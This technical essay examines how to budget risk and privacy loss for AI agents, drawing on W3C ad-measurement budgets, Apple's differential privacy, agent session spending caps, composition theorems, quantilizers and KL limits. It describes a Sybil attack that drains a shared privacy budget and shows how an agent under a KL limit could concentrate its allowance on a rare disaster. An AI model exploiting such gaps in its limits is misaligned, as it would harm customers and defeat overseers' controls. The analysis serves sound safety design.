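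The other theorem covers data that is fixed from the start, and adds a shared limit on top of the separate budgets. If many queriers each take a small measurement and ask a follow-up question only when the result is high, the shared budget is more likely to run out when the hidden record is present. A newcomer whose query fails therefore learns something about the record, and this doesn't count against its own budget. Tholoniat and colleagues again derive an excess that grows in proportion to n, provided n is at least 4 ln 2 / (1 − e^(−ε/2))², or 18 when ε = 1. The excess can keep growing only if the shared budget grows too, because the shared budget limits what all the queriers can learn together, and so what any one of them can learn.

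Concealing refusals does not fix the problem. Under individual accounting, people who have run out of budget silently drop out of the data, which changes the noisy totals the newcomer receives. A version of the theorem holds in this case too.

These results are about information, so they do not undermine limits on money. If each customer can receive at most $200 a month, adding a cap for the whole shop can only lower what a customer receives. The results matter to agents when the harm comes from what someone can learn, or when the shop estimates each agent's risk separately and one agent's output changes another's risk.

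Separate budgets work under what Tholoniat and colleagues call the *siloing assumption*. Each querier's data may depend only on that querier's own past results, and other queriers' results must never affect which of its queries a shared limit blocks. The second condition is met if the queriers never reach the shared limit or if they work with entirely different devices. Tholoniat and colleagues consider full separation almost certainly unattainable in practice and advise against loosening shared limits to get closer to it. Full separation is just as unlikely in a shop whose agents all read and write the same customer files.

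### A global budget and the attack on it

Tholoniat and colleagues solve this with a *global budget* for each week of data that a device stores, shared by every querier that uses that data. They prove that the combined privacy loss to all queriers stays within this budget even if the queriers influence one another. Separate budgets failed because no single budget covered the information that passed between queriers. The global budget includes that information because it covers everything that any querier learns.

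But anyone who can draw on a shared budget can also use it up. An attacker can register many domain names that pose as different queriers, known as *Sybils*. When a user visits the attacker's site, the site records fake ads and redirects the browser through the Sybils, each of which requests a report that uses up its full budget. In the paper's main tests, each querier has a budget of 1 and the global budget is 8, so eight Sybils can drain the global budget in a single visit. An honest merchant whom the user visits later that week gets empty reports.

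The shop's limit of about ten conversations a year per person has the same weakness. Anyone who can get the agent to open Alice's record ten times can lock her out of customer service.

The obvious defences don't protect the budget well. A tight cap on the number of requests blocks honest sites, because most honest requests use no budget, and a cap loose enough for those sites leaves room for an attacker. A cap on how fast the budget can drain stops a sudden attack but not a slow one. A cap on the budget that each click can use works better, but a site that gets many clicks from the same user could still drain the whole budget.

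*Big Bird* relies on the fact that honest measurement needs a user to see an ad on one site and buy something on another. It sets one quota on how much of the global budget queriers can use as a result of ads from any one site, and another on how much they can use as a result of purchases at any one site. It also lets each user action, such as a click, bring in at most two or three domains. A request has to fit within the querier's budget, the global budget and both kinds of quota. If any of them lacks room, the browser deducts nothing from any of them and leaves that week's data out of the report. To do serious damage, an attacker therefore needs many actions by real users as well as many domains.

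The quotas also determine how large the global budget must be. Let N be the number of sites where a typical user's purchases trigger a charge in one period, M the number of sites whose ads contribute, and n the number of purchase sites that draw on any one ad site. Ignoring queries that cover several advertisers, the formula is

ε_global = max(N, n·M) · ε_querier.

Tholoniat and colleagues estimated these numbers from 30 days of traffic released by the advertising company Criteo, with budgets that renewed daily. To accommodate 85% of devices, they set N = 4, M = 2 and n = 4, which gives a global budget of 8. Accommodating 99% would take a global budget of 32. Raising the budget so that fewer honest users hit the limit weakens the guarantee for everyone.

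They then replayed the traffic from 1.4 million devices, including 5.6 million purchases or other outcomes, and measured the error in the statistics of 526 advertisers. Without an attack, the median error was 5.2%, with or without a global budget. They added an attacker with 25 Sybils and the traffic of the ten busiest sites, which raised the median error to 48.5% with a global budget alone and 5.5% when quotas were added. An attacker who somehow knew every device's remaining quotas could still raise it to 28.6%.

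The error also depended on the size of the quotas. With a quota of 0.5 for each ad site, the error was 14% even without an attacker, because honest sites used theirs up. With a quota of 5, the attacker could raise the error to about 20%. The attack was simulated and the data came from a single advertising intermediary, so real traffic may put more strain on the budgets. *Big Bird* does not protect sites that do business with the attacker, for instance by showing the attacker's ads, because the attacker can exhaust their quotas.

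The shop could likewise let an account draw on Alice's budget only if the account has a real order that involves her, and let each account use only part of that budget. A stranger would then have to buy something to use any of the budget, and would need several accounts with orders to use all of it.

According to Tholoniat and colleagues, two of whom edit the W3C specification, W3C adopted their method for managing budgets in its draft and added a section on the limits of separate budgets. In the September 2026 draft, W3C accepts that neither part of the siloing assumption can hold in practice, but still calls each site's separate budget the primary protection and the global budget a backstop. It does so because so many sites must share the global budget that it has to be too large to give meaningful protection alone. Tholoniat and colleagues, by contrast, keep the separate budgets to preserve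 the system's usefulness and make no privacy claim for them.

A global budget of 8 gives a proven but weak guarantee, since it allows one person's data to make an outcome about 3,000 times as likely. A budget of 1 per site would be much stronger, but its proof depends on conditions that W3C itself says don't hold. For agents, only the shared total should count as a guarantee, though separate budgets within it are useful for spreading access fairly and containing faults.

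### Does a limit on risk belong to acts or to persons?

Moral philosophers have argued over a similar choice of unit. *Absolutist* moral theories hold that certain kinds of act, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) examines how such theories can handle uncertainty. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) describes Jackson and Smith's main case, in which a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose, and the only way to save the ten is to shoot the skier.

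A natural answer is to set a threshold. If the chance that the skier is innocent is low enough, shooting is permissible, and above that level it is wrong. Jackson and Smith argue that a threshold of this kind leads to paradox. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives a general version of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. An act known to be of some kind K is wrong, whatever good it would do.
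2. If the chance that an act is of kind K is below a threshold t, enough good can make the act permissible. If the chance is above t, nothing can.
3. Acts A and B each have a chance just below t of being of kind K, and each would do enough good whether or not the other takes place. Each is therefore permissible, whether or not the agent also does the other.
4. The chance that at least one of them is of kind K is above t, so doing both is wrong.
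5. But if each of two acts is permissible whether or not the agent also does the other, then doing both is permissible.

The last two steps contradict each other. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and two skiers on different slopes are each about to set off an avalanche. Each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one alone is permissible, but shooting both is wrong because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.84%. The arithmetic is the same as for the two bets in the discussion of value-at-risk. The contradiction arises only if the risks don't coincide completely. If the skiers were certain to be either both innocent or both guilty, the chance would stay at 4%.

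Removing the threshold also causes problems. Huemer points out that if any chance above zero makes an act wrong, an absolute duty to keep promises forbids nearly everything, since almost any act might break a forgotten promise. If the prohibition applies only when the chance is exactly 100%, it almost never applies. Similarly, a shop that banned any risk of disclosure would have to shut its agent down, while a shop that banned only acts certain to disclose something would permit almost anything.

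Huemer extends the argument to every theory in which one kind of reason outranks any amount of another. Suppose producing a masterpiece matters more than any amount of help for the poor, but only if the chance of producing one exceeds a threshold t. A donor has $20,000. Two artists need $10,000 each, and with it each would have a chance just under t of producing a masterpiece. The donor should give the money to the poor if it counts as two gifts, but to the artists if it counts as one, because the chance that at least one of them succeeds is above t. A safety limit on each action has the same defect if no benefit can outweigh it, because an agent can change whether an action is allowed by splitting it in two.

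Aboodi and colleagues reply that the threshold view can avoid the paradox if the prohibition depends on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier faces only a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, which is under the threshold. Neither faces the 7.84% risk, so neither has grounds to object to the pair of shots, and step 4 fails. The limit then applies to the risk each person bears, so the number of acts no longer matters in itself.

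This helps when the risks fall on different people, but the conflict can return when they fall on the same person. Suppose two conversations would each put Alice's data at an independent 0.8% risk, under her limit of 1%. Either one is acceptable, but together they exceed the limit, and Alice can object. A ledger resolves the conflict by denying step 3. Once one conversation has taken place, Alice has only 0.2% left, so the other is permissible only if the agent has not held the first. A limit that applies to each act in isolation cannot resolve the conflict, because it does not count earlier risks.

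Later work has also looked for a better rule for individual acts. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) proposes assigning a "duty value" to each outcome and ruling out any act whose expected duty value is too low. The agent then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value. This lets absolutists treat risk as a matter of degree. But if the duty values of separate acts add up, two acts that each narrowly pass the cutoff can fail it together, so someone still has to decide whether the cutoff applies to one act or to a whole course of action.

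A limit for each person also has a gap, as Huemer's example of criminal trials shows. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Huemer suggests that her view would forbid setting up any court system, because any standard of proof short of certainty will convict some innocent people over time. Suppose each convicted defendant has a 1% chance of being innocent. Then 10,000 convictions will include about 100 innocent people, although no defendant's own risk was above 1%. If a wrong requires someone whose own risk was too high, the courts have done nothing wrong. But if the state is also responsible for how many innocent people it punishes, it needs a limit on that number as well. Likewise, the shop's agent can keep within every customer's limit and still disclose the data of many customers, and only a budget for the whole shop would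 prevent that.

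## Choose the period and when the budget renews

The budgets for each customer and for the whole shop need a period. The shop's agent can refund each customer up to $200 a month, which allows $2,400 in a year and $24,000 in ten years. A budget of B that renews every period allows n·B over n periods. It limits the rate of harm, but the total can grow for as long as the agent runs.

### Harm that heals and harm that lasts

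A rate is the right thing to limit if the harm heals. Suppose the agent can hand up to 10 difficult cases a week to the shop's staff, who clear half of their backlog each week. If Hₜ is the backlog in week t, B the weekly budget and r the share that the staff clear, then

Hₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − r)·Hₜ + B.

A backlog that starts at zero never exceeds B/r, which here is 20 cases, however many years the agent runs. At that size, the staff clear B cases a week, which is the most the agent can add. If the staff clear nothing, the backlog can grow by 10 cases every week.

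A disclosure of personal data can't be undone. The shop wanted to keep each person's chance of disclosure under 1% a year. If that budget renews every year and the risks are independent, someone who stays a customer for 50 years faces a chance of up to 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. To keep the chance under 1% over a customer's lifetime, the shop can't renew the budget. At a 0.1% risk per conversation, Alice can then have about ten conversations with the agent in her lifetime.

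Some harm lasts until someone repairs it. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes charging each action for the loss likely to remain after any recovery or compensation, and returning the charge if a compensation succeeds. If the purchasing agent orders the wrong part for $90 and the supplier takes it back at full price, the $90 goes back into the budget. This is safer than renewal by date, which restores the budget even if nobody has repaired the harm. But Mohammadi warns that colluding agents can manipulate refunds, so the proof of repair has to come from outside the agent, such as from the supplier's receipt. The paper's simulation leaves refunds out, so it does not show how well they would work.

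### Apple's daily privacy budget

Apple renewed its privacy budget daily, although privacy loss is not undone over time. From 2016, Macs and iPhones whose owners had opted in sent Apple records of the emojis and new words they typed. The device first added random noise to these records, much as in randomised response. Apple did not say how much privacy loss it allowed, but Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked it out from the software.

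The system kept its settings in four files that anyone could open. They listed the loss ε for each kind of record, the number of records that each budget gained, and how often it gained them. Tang and colleagues decompiled the code and followed it with a debugger to confirm what these numbers did. They also changed the setting for ε and saw the noise change to match. For the four uses that Apple had announced, the settings on macOS 10.12.3 were as follows:

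| Data | Loss per record | Records per day | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emojis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links that open a page inside an app | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search suggestions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

A privacy loss of 1 or 2 per record is in the range that researchers commonly use. But the budgets renewed every day, so the settings allowed a loss of 16 for each day since the owner opted in, which adds up to 5,840 after a year. The Macs did not yet send the app links, so the actual maximum was 6 a day, or 2,190 a year. On iOS 10.1.1 it was 14 a day.

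Unused budget carried over, so a device could exceed even the daily figure. Tang and colleagues give the example of someone who types no emojis for 20 days and then types two in each of ten languages. The device can send ten of those records in its next report and ten in the one after, although the emoji budget grows by only one record a day.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, gave Wired an example of what such numbers mean. Suppose a phone's owner has a one-in-a-million medical condition, and the phone reports on it daily with a privacy loss of 14. One report can multiply the odds that the owner has the condition by e^14, or about 1.2 million, which makes it slightly more likely than not. A second report can make it almost certain. This is a worst case in which the whole day's loss concerns a single fact, whereas Apple divided its budget among several kinds of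 data.

Apple objected to the addition. It told Wired that it does not link different kinds of data or build profiles of people over time, and that it throws away identifiers such as IP addresses. Korolova replied that differential privacy is meant to protect people even if the company behaves badly, and that Apple could change its other safeguards without users knowing. The 5,840 is therefore an upper limit on what someone could learn by keeping and linking every record. Apple probably learned far less, but that conclusion depends on trusting Apple, and the part of the protection that requires no trust had no yearly or lifetime maximum.

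Apple has since published many of its settings. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives an ε of 2 or 4 per record and a limit of one or two records a day for each feature, which allows a total privacy loss of 38 a day across features. The privacy blogger Ted, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, converts Apple's figures into daily values that total 54. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* explains that the guarantee covers a single event, such as typing one emoji, so it doesn't limit a person's total privacy loss.

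None of these documents sets a lifetime limit. The digital rights group Access Now made this point in *Differential privacy, part 3*, soon after the overview appeared, but also judged that Apple's system protects users well in practice. Deleting old records limits how many an analyst can combine, but the overview allows Apple to keep them for up to 18 months, which covers more than 500 daily budgets. Apple's later post on Genmoji, its custom emoji generator, gives no ε and no limit for any period.

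### Fixed, rolling and lifetime budgets

If the purchasing agent's daily budget of $250 resets at midnight, the agent can spend $250 at 23:58 and another $250 at 00:02. It then spends $500 within four minutes while staying within its budget on both days. Any budget of B with a fixed reset time allows the agent to spend up to 2B around the reset.

A *rolling window* prevents this. Before each purchase, the software adds the price to everything the agent spent in the last 24 hours and allows the purchase only if the total is at most $250. An agent that spends the full amount at 23:58 has to wait until 23:58 the next day to spend more. Google's *Private Aggregation API fundamentals* describes a budget like this that limits how much a browser contributes to a site's statistics over roughly the last 24 hours. The drawback is that the ledger has to keep the time of every recent charge, while a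 fixed window needs only one running sum.

| Type of budget | Most within a few minutes | Most in any 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed day | 2B | 366B |
| Daily, with unused budget carried over | Everything saved up | 365B plus the balance at the start |
| Rolling 24 hours | B | 365B |
| Lifetime | B | B |

Over a year, a rolling window allows almost as much as a fixed one, so neither stops a patient attacker. In Mohammadi's simulation, budgets that reset with each window let through 72% of a campaign spread over three windows. A designer can combine short windows, which limit bursts, with long ones, which limit campaigns. The shop could allow each customer $200 in any 30 days, $600 in any year and $1,500 in total, and pay a refund only if it fits within all three limits.

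The length of the period also matters when comparing budgets. According to Ted's list, the Wikimedia Foundation publishes page-view statistics with an ε of 0.72 per user per day, and Google publishes travel statistics with an ε of 2 per user per week. By simple addition, Wikimedia's budget allows a total ε of 263 per user per year and Google's allows 104, even though Wikimedia's stated ε is smaller.

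A period can also be based on when the data was stored instead of when it is queried, as in the W3C system for measuring ads. A site that has used up its budget for the ads a browser stored in the first week of March can't use those ads again in April, but ads from later weeks have new budgets. W3C calls the choice of a week "largely arbitrary". A longer period would give sites a larger budget for when they need it, at the same rate of privacy loss, but a site that ran out would wait longer for the next one.

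Budgets of this kind protect a secret only if it appears in a single period's data. Ted points out that each of LinkedIn's monthly reports on job skills covers the previous five years. A user whose skills stay the same can therefore appear in 60 reports, and a loss of 0.1 per report adds up to 6. Alice's address appears in every order she places. If each month's orders had their own budget, the budget for her address would in effect renew every month.

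Even a permanent budget can cover too little. In 2017, Access Now examined the code of Google's Chrome browser and found 135 measurements that Chrome could report with random noise. Repeated reports of the same value for the same measurement shared one budget of either 4.39 or 7.78, which never renewed. But similar values and related measurements had separate budgets. For example, when someone dismissed a site's banner for installing an app, Chrome had already reported that the banner appeared, so reports about one visit drew on two budgets. A lifetime budget for Alice's address has to cover every record and tool through which the agent could disclose it.

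### Budgets that last one session

Companies that sell agent software already offer spending caps, but these usually last for one session. *Budget*, part of the software company Docker's documentation for its agent tool, describes caps on money, *tokens* (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and working time. An agent shares its budget with any other agents it hands work to. The total carries over between messages, but a new session starts with a fresh budget, and Docker says the cap is "not a lifetime quota across sessions".

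Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a similar cap for agents that run on its Claude models. All the agents working in parallel within a session share one budget, which covers the list price of the models' tokens, web searches and running time. A company can set up a deployment that starts many sessions, but Anthropic copies the cap to each session and does not limit their combined spending. With a cap of $20 and 100 sessions a day, the deployment can spend $2,000 a day.

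Both caps can overshoot slightly because the software checks them between steps. Docker lets the current turn finish, and Anthropic lets each thread finish its current request, so a session with 20 threads can go over by 20 requests. Docker counts models without a known price as free and shows a warning, so its cap doesn't limit their cost. Anthropic refuses to start a session with a budget if one of its models has no list price.

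These caps work well against the retry loops that Khan catalogued, provided the loop stays inside one session. If each retry opens a new session, it gets a new budget. The caps also limit the cost of running the agent, not the harm it does. At one cent per model call, a $0.50 budget allows about 50 calls, and a single call is enough to pay a $50 refund or email a customer list to a stranger.

### When a lifetime budget runs out

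When the budget runs out, the safest response is usually to stop, but stopping halfway through a task can also do harm. If an agent stops after cancelling Alice's old order but before placing the new one, she has neither. At the cap, Anthropic's platform still records the results of actions under way but makes no further model requests, so the agent can't place the new order. A designer can avoid this by letting a task start only if the remaining budget covers all of it.

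How well a stop holds also depends on the rules for lifting it. Docker ends the run, and the operator has to edit a configuration file to raise the limit. Anthropic pauses the session and resumes it automatically when someone raises or removes the cap. That is reasonable for computing costs, but a lifetime limit on disclosure offers little protection if the shop can raise it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Someone also has to help Alice after her tenth conversation. If the shop sends her to a second agent with its own budget, the risk continues, but the first ledger no longer records it.

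An alternative is to allow exceptions and record them. In Mohammadi's design, a human or other authority can approve an action beyond the budget, but the charge goes to a separate, audited allocation and the budget stays the same. The record shows how much extra risk someone chose to accept. However, Mohammadi does not count approved losses as overruns, and a disclosure harms Alice just as much if a manager approved it. Exceptions therefore need their own limit, and a person's lifetime total has to include them.

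Exceptions to a budget can add up in Google's service for combining advertising reports. Normally, once a company has successfully processed a group of reports, it cannot include that group in a later batch (Google, *Privacy protections for aggregatable reports*). Google's *Aggregate Report Accounting Budget Recovery Criteria & Process* (Eke, 2024) proposed letting companies try again if a job had used up the budget and returned a wrong result or none. Companies would have to give a reason, could make up to two requests a week, and could recover the budget for each group only once.

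One recovery lets a company process the same data twice, so if each use consumes ε, the real lifetime limit is 2ε. Failures in Google's own service did not count towards either cap. Eke acknowledged that a dishonest company could request recovery for all its jobs, and planned to suspend companies that recovered too large a share. The proposal also included a public ledger of recoveries and the reasons for them. A designer who allows one full repeat has to set the ordinary budget at B/2 to keep the true total within B.

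The remaining option is to retire whatever the budget protects. W3C does this when it stops using a week's ads, and the shop could permanently remove the agent's access to Alice's record. Some secrets can be replaced instead. If Alice's bank cancels her card number and issues a new one, earlier leaks of the old number no longer put her money at risk, so the new number can start with a new budget. A medical diagnosis can't be replaced, so its budget should never renew.

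## Bound the total before the agents run

Once a designer has chosen a unit of account and a period, a composition theorem can give a limit on the total before any agent starts. The designer needs to know how many episodes the period will contain and the most each one can add. The simplest theorem sums these amounts. For privacy loss, a second theorem gives a much smaller limit when there are many small losses, because they partly cancel. Most of the harm that agents do doesn't cancel this way.

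### Basic composition

Suppose n releases of data about the same people are each differentially private, the first with parameters ε₁ and δ₁, the second with ε₂ and δ₂, and so on. *Basic composition* states that all the releases together are differentially private with

ε = ε₁ + … + εₙ and δ = δ₁ + … + δₙ.

Rogers and colleagues explain that an analyst may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, but has to fix the number of releases and their parameters in advance.

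When the releases are independent and every δ is zero, the proof multiplies their probabilities, as it does for disjoint composition. The ratio between the probabilities of the same outputs under the two datasets is at most e^ε₁ · e^ε₂ · … · e^εₙ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ).

Randomised response shows when the total is that high. Suppose a program holds Alice's yes-or-no answer, reports it correctly with probability 0.525 and otherwise reports the opposite. Each report has ε = 0.1. If the program makes 100 independent reports and all of them are "yes", that result is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely if Alice's answer is yes as if it is no. A bound on the total that covers this result must be at least 10. But even if her answer is yes, the chance of this result is about 1 in 10^28. Steinke makes the same point with noisy counts. Addition gives the best possible bound that covers every outcome,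 but the outcomes that reach it are extremely rare.

### Why privacy losses partly cancel

*Advanced composition* accepts a small extra failure probability δ′ in exchange for a lower ε. For n releases that each have the same ε, the version that Whitehouse and colleagues give is

total ε = ε·√(2n·ln(1/δ′)) + n·ε·(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

With ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10^-5, the two theorems give these totals:

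| Releases | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.57 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 98 |

Addition gives the lower total for up to 25 releases, and the advanced bound is lower from 26 on. Both are valid, so a designer can use whichever is lower.

The advanced bound grows more slowly because privacy loss can be negative. The loss is +0.1 when the program reports Alice's answer correctly and −0.1 when it reports the opposite, because the opposite report is evidence for the wrong answer and offsets an earlier correct one. The average loss per report is 0.525 × 0.1 − 0.475 × 0.1, or about 0.005, a twentieth of the maximum.

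The average is this small for every release with a loss between −ε and ε. Let Z be the loss when the true dataset is x. Then e^(−Z) is the probability of the output under x′ divided by its probability under x. Averaging this ratio over the outputs that x produces gives the sum of all the probabilities under x′, which is exactly 1. Steinke combines this with Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result which holds for any random quantity Z between −ε and ε and any number t:

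average of e^(tZ) ≤ exp(t·(average of Z) + t²ε²/2).

Setting t = −1 gives 1 ≤ exp(−(average of Z) + ε²/2), so the average loss is at most ε²/2. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.005.

Over n independent releases, the average losses add up to at most nε²/2. The variances add up to at most nε², so the standard deviation of the total, which measures the typical size of its fluctuations, is at most ε√n. For 100 of Alice's reports, the total loss averages about 0.5 and has a standard deviation of about 1. The total would exceed 5.3 only if at least 77 of the 100 reports were correct, and the chance of that is under 1 in 100,000.

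To turn this into a guarantee, one might treat the total as following a bell curve. Steinke explains that the error in this approximation is on the order of 1/√n, which is far larger than a δ′ of 10^-5. The proof instead applies Hoeffding's lemma to each release and multiplies the results. If S is the total loss, then for any positive t,

average of e^(tS) ≤ exp(nε²·t(t + 1)/2).

A total above some level s makes e^(tS) larger than e^(ts), so it can't happen often without pushing this average too high. With the best choice of t,

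Pr[S ≥ s] ≤ exp(−(s − nε²/2)² / (2nε²)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ′ and solving for s gives

s = nε²/2 + ε·√(2n·ln(1/δ′)).

For small ε, this is almost the same as the formula above. The first term comes from the average and grows in proportion to n, while the second comes from the fluctuations and grows with the square root of n, so the first eventually becomes larger. With ε = 0.1, this happens after about 9,200 releases. With ε = 1, cancellation helps much less. For 100 releases, the advanced bound is 94, compared with 100 from adding up the ε of each release.

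A total ε of 98 gives no meaningful protection, so the theorem is mainly useful for dividing up a small total. To keep the total at ε = 1 over 10,000 releases, basic composition allows each release an ε of 0.0001. Advanced composition with δ′ = 10^-5 allows about 0.002, 20 times as much, so each statistic needs far less noise. Software can often do better by computing the distribution of the total loss instead of bounding it. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) does this by adding up the random losses of the separate releases.

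### Money and deleted files

Advanced composition does not tighten the bound on the shop's risk of disclosure, because that risk comes entirely from δ, and advanced composition adds the δs just as basic composition does.

Refunds are never negative, so one cannot cancel another. A customer who asks for nothing does not return the $50 the shop paid someone else, and an episode in which an agent deletes no files does not restore the files it deleted earlier. The expected total therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and only the deviation from it grows with the square root of that number.

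The same lemma gives the size of that deviation. Suppose each episode costs between 0 and b, with an average of μ, and the episodes are independent. Subtracting b/2 from each cost gives a quantity between −b/2 and b/2, so the lemma applies with b/2 in place of ε. For one episode's cost c, it gives

average of e^(t(c − μ)) ≤ exp(t²b²/8).

Multiplying over n episodes and choosing the best t as before gives *Hoeffding's inequality*:

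Pr[total ≥ nμ + s] ≤ exp(−2s² / (nb²)).

The total therefore stays below nμ + b·√(n·ln(1/δ)/2), except with probability δ.

Suppose the shop's refunds average $5 per conversation, because most customers ask for none, and the maximum is still $50. With δ = 10^-5:

| Conversations | Expected refunds | Margin | Bound on the total | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50 | $379 | $429 | $500 |
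| 1,000 | $5,000 | $3,794 | $8,794 | $50,000 |
| 100,000 | $500,000 | $37,936 | $537,936 | $5,000,000 |

From one row to the next, the expected refunds grow a hundredfold and the margin tenfold. This helps the shop plan, since it can set aside $8,794 for 1,000 conversations instead of $50,000. But the average refund doesn't fall as conversations increase, so if $5 per conversation is too much, running more of them only makes it more certain that the shop will lose too much.

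Hoeffding's inequality is also very loose for rare harm. Suppose an agent permanently deletes one wrong file in 0.1% of episodes and none in the rest. Over 10,000 episodes, the expected number of deletions is 10, but the inequality adds a margin of 240. If the episodes are independent, an exact calculation shows that the probability of more than 26 deletions is below 10^-5. Designers should therefore use the exact distribution for rare accidents.

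Both calculations assume independence, but agents that share a model may all fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a software update makes the agent refund $50 in every conversation, and otherwise it refunds nothing. Refunds still average $5 per conversation, but the total for 1,000 conversations is $50,000 with probability 10%, far above the bound of $8,794. The inequality still holds under some dependence, as long as the average refund for the next conversation is at most $5 whatever happened in the earlier ones. This condition fails after the faulty update, when the average is $50, and also when a customer discovers how to get a refund every time. The only bound that holds in all these cases is the limit of $50 per conversation multiplied by the number of conversations.

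### Quantilizers

The privacy theorems carry over exactly when the limit on an agent is a limit on a ratio of probabilities. The designer compares the agent with a trusted *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, instead of comparing two datasets. The policy could describe how the shop's experienced staff reply to customers. If in every episode, whatever happened before, the agent makes each possible reply at least e^(−ε) times and at most e^ε times as likely as the staff would, both theorems apply, because their proofs don't depend on the probabilities coming from datasets.

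With ε = 0.1 and 100 episodes, adding up the ε values shows that the agent makes any combined outcome at most 22,000 times as likely as the staff would. Advanced composition lowers the factor to about 200, plus an extra probability of 10^-5. Both bounds also cover the consequences of the replies, as long as customers and software react to a reply the same way whoever wrote it.

A *quantilizer* has this kind of limit in one direction only. Jessica Taylor proposed it as an alternative to agents that always choose the action with the highest estimated value, since that action may score well only because the estimate is wrong. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines it exactly. The quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted distribution by estimated value, keeps the best fraction q, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the trusted probabilities.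 With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best 10% of what the staff might do. The probabilities it keeps add up to q, so it divides them by q to make them add up to 1. If the trusted distribution chooses action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer therefore chooses it with probability at most D(a)/q.

The same factor limits the expected harm, provided harm can't be negative. *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by MIRI, the research institute where she worked, states that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. If the staff disclose an address in one reply in a million, the quantilizer does so in at most one in 100,000.

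Over n episodes, the factor for a combined outcome can reach (1/q)^n. Suppose a customer can reconstruct a secret only if three conversations each reveal a different piece of it, and the staff would reveal each piece with probability 1 in 1,000. The staff would reveal all three with probability 1 in a billion. If the revealing replies rank among the best 10%, the quantilizer reveals each piece with probability 1 in 100 and all three with probability 1 in a million. That is 1,000 times the staff's risk, although the factor in each conversation is only 10.

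Advanced composition does not help here. Differential privacy limits the probability ratio in both directions, which prevents every output from having the maximum loss. A quantilizer has no lower limit because it never chooses the actions it has discarded. Every action it chooses, apart from one that straddles the cutoff, is exactly 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution. For q = 0.1, the logarithm of the ratio is therefore about 2.3 every time, with nothing to cancel it.

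The factor (1/q)^n matters only for harm that requires several episodes to go wrong together. If a single bad reply is enough to cause harm, the expected number of bad replies over n episodes is at most n/q times the trusted rate for one episode, a bound that grows only in proportion to n. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains quantilizers with a large heap of apples, only one of which is rotten, so a random choice is very likely safe. But the small risk adds up over many choices, as the shop's risk of disclosure does.

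MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A designer can keep the combined factor at 10 by choosing a larger q for each episode. This q has to be about 0.46 for three episodes and about 0.998 for 1,000. At 0.998, the agent discards only the worst 0.2% of what the staff might do and is hardly more capable than they are.

These limits also assume an exact quantilizer. Carey points out that a trained one learns from only a sample of demonstrations and only approximates the right probabilities. In three simulated tasks, trained quantilizers did better than agents that maximised the stated reward, but in two of the tasks they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Repetition magnifies errors in the probabilities. If the true factor is 11 per episode instead of 10, the combined factor after 100 episodes can be about 14,000 times larger than the designer calculated.

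### Kullback–Leibler limits

Developers of language models more often limit the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For an agent's policy π and a base policy β, it is the average of the log-ratio over the actions that the agent takes:

KL(π‖β) = sum over actions a of π(a)·ln( π(a)/β(a) ).

In differential privacy, this divergence is the average privacy loss rather than the largest. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, developers often penalise the divergence to keep the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

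Per-episode KL limits add up across episodes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that the divergence over an agent's lifetime equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. An agent with a limit of 0.1 per episode can therefore reach a divergence of 10 after 100 episodes.

But a small average log-ratio allows a very large ratio for a rare outcome. Suppose the trusted policy causes some disaster in one episode in a million, and one such episode is enough. The highest chances of disaster under different limits are:

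| Limit on each episode | In one episode | In 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the trusted policy | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Every ratio at most e^0.1 | 0.00011% | 0.011% |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| KL at most 0.1 | 1.2% | 70% |

In the last row, the agent behaves almost exactly like the trusted policy but uses its whole allowance to make the disaster more likely. If the limit of 10 covers all 100 episodes together, the agent can make the disaster certain, because that takes a KL divergence of only 9.2. The quantilizer's KL divergence of 2.3 per episode would exceed a per-episode limit of 0.1, yet its risk of disaster in one episode is only about one in a thousand.

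Cohen and colleagues write that a small KL divergence keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. Steinke rejects KL as a measure of privacy because it isn't sensitive enough to rare bad events. The figures in the table support Steinke when the disaster has a probability of one in a million under the base policy. A KL limit works much better when that probability is far smaller. At 10^-100, for example, a divergence of 10 over the agent's lifetime keeps the chance of disaster below about 5%.

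Cohen and colleagues' main concern is that the base policy is usually only an imitation of a trusted one. Suppose the staff never disclose an address, but a model trained on their replies does so in 0.1% of conversations because its training data doesn't rule the behaviour out. An agent identical to this model has a KL of zero from it but an infinite KL from the staff, because the agent sometimes discloses an address and they never do.

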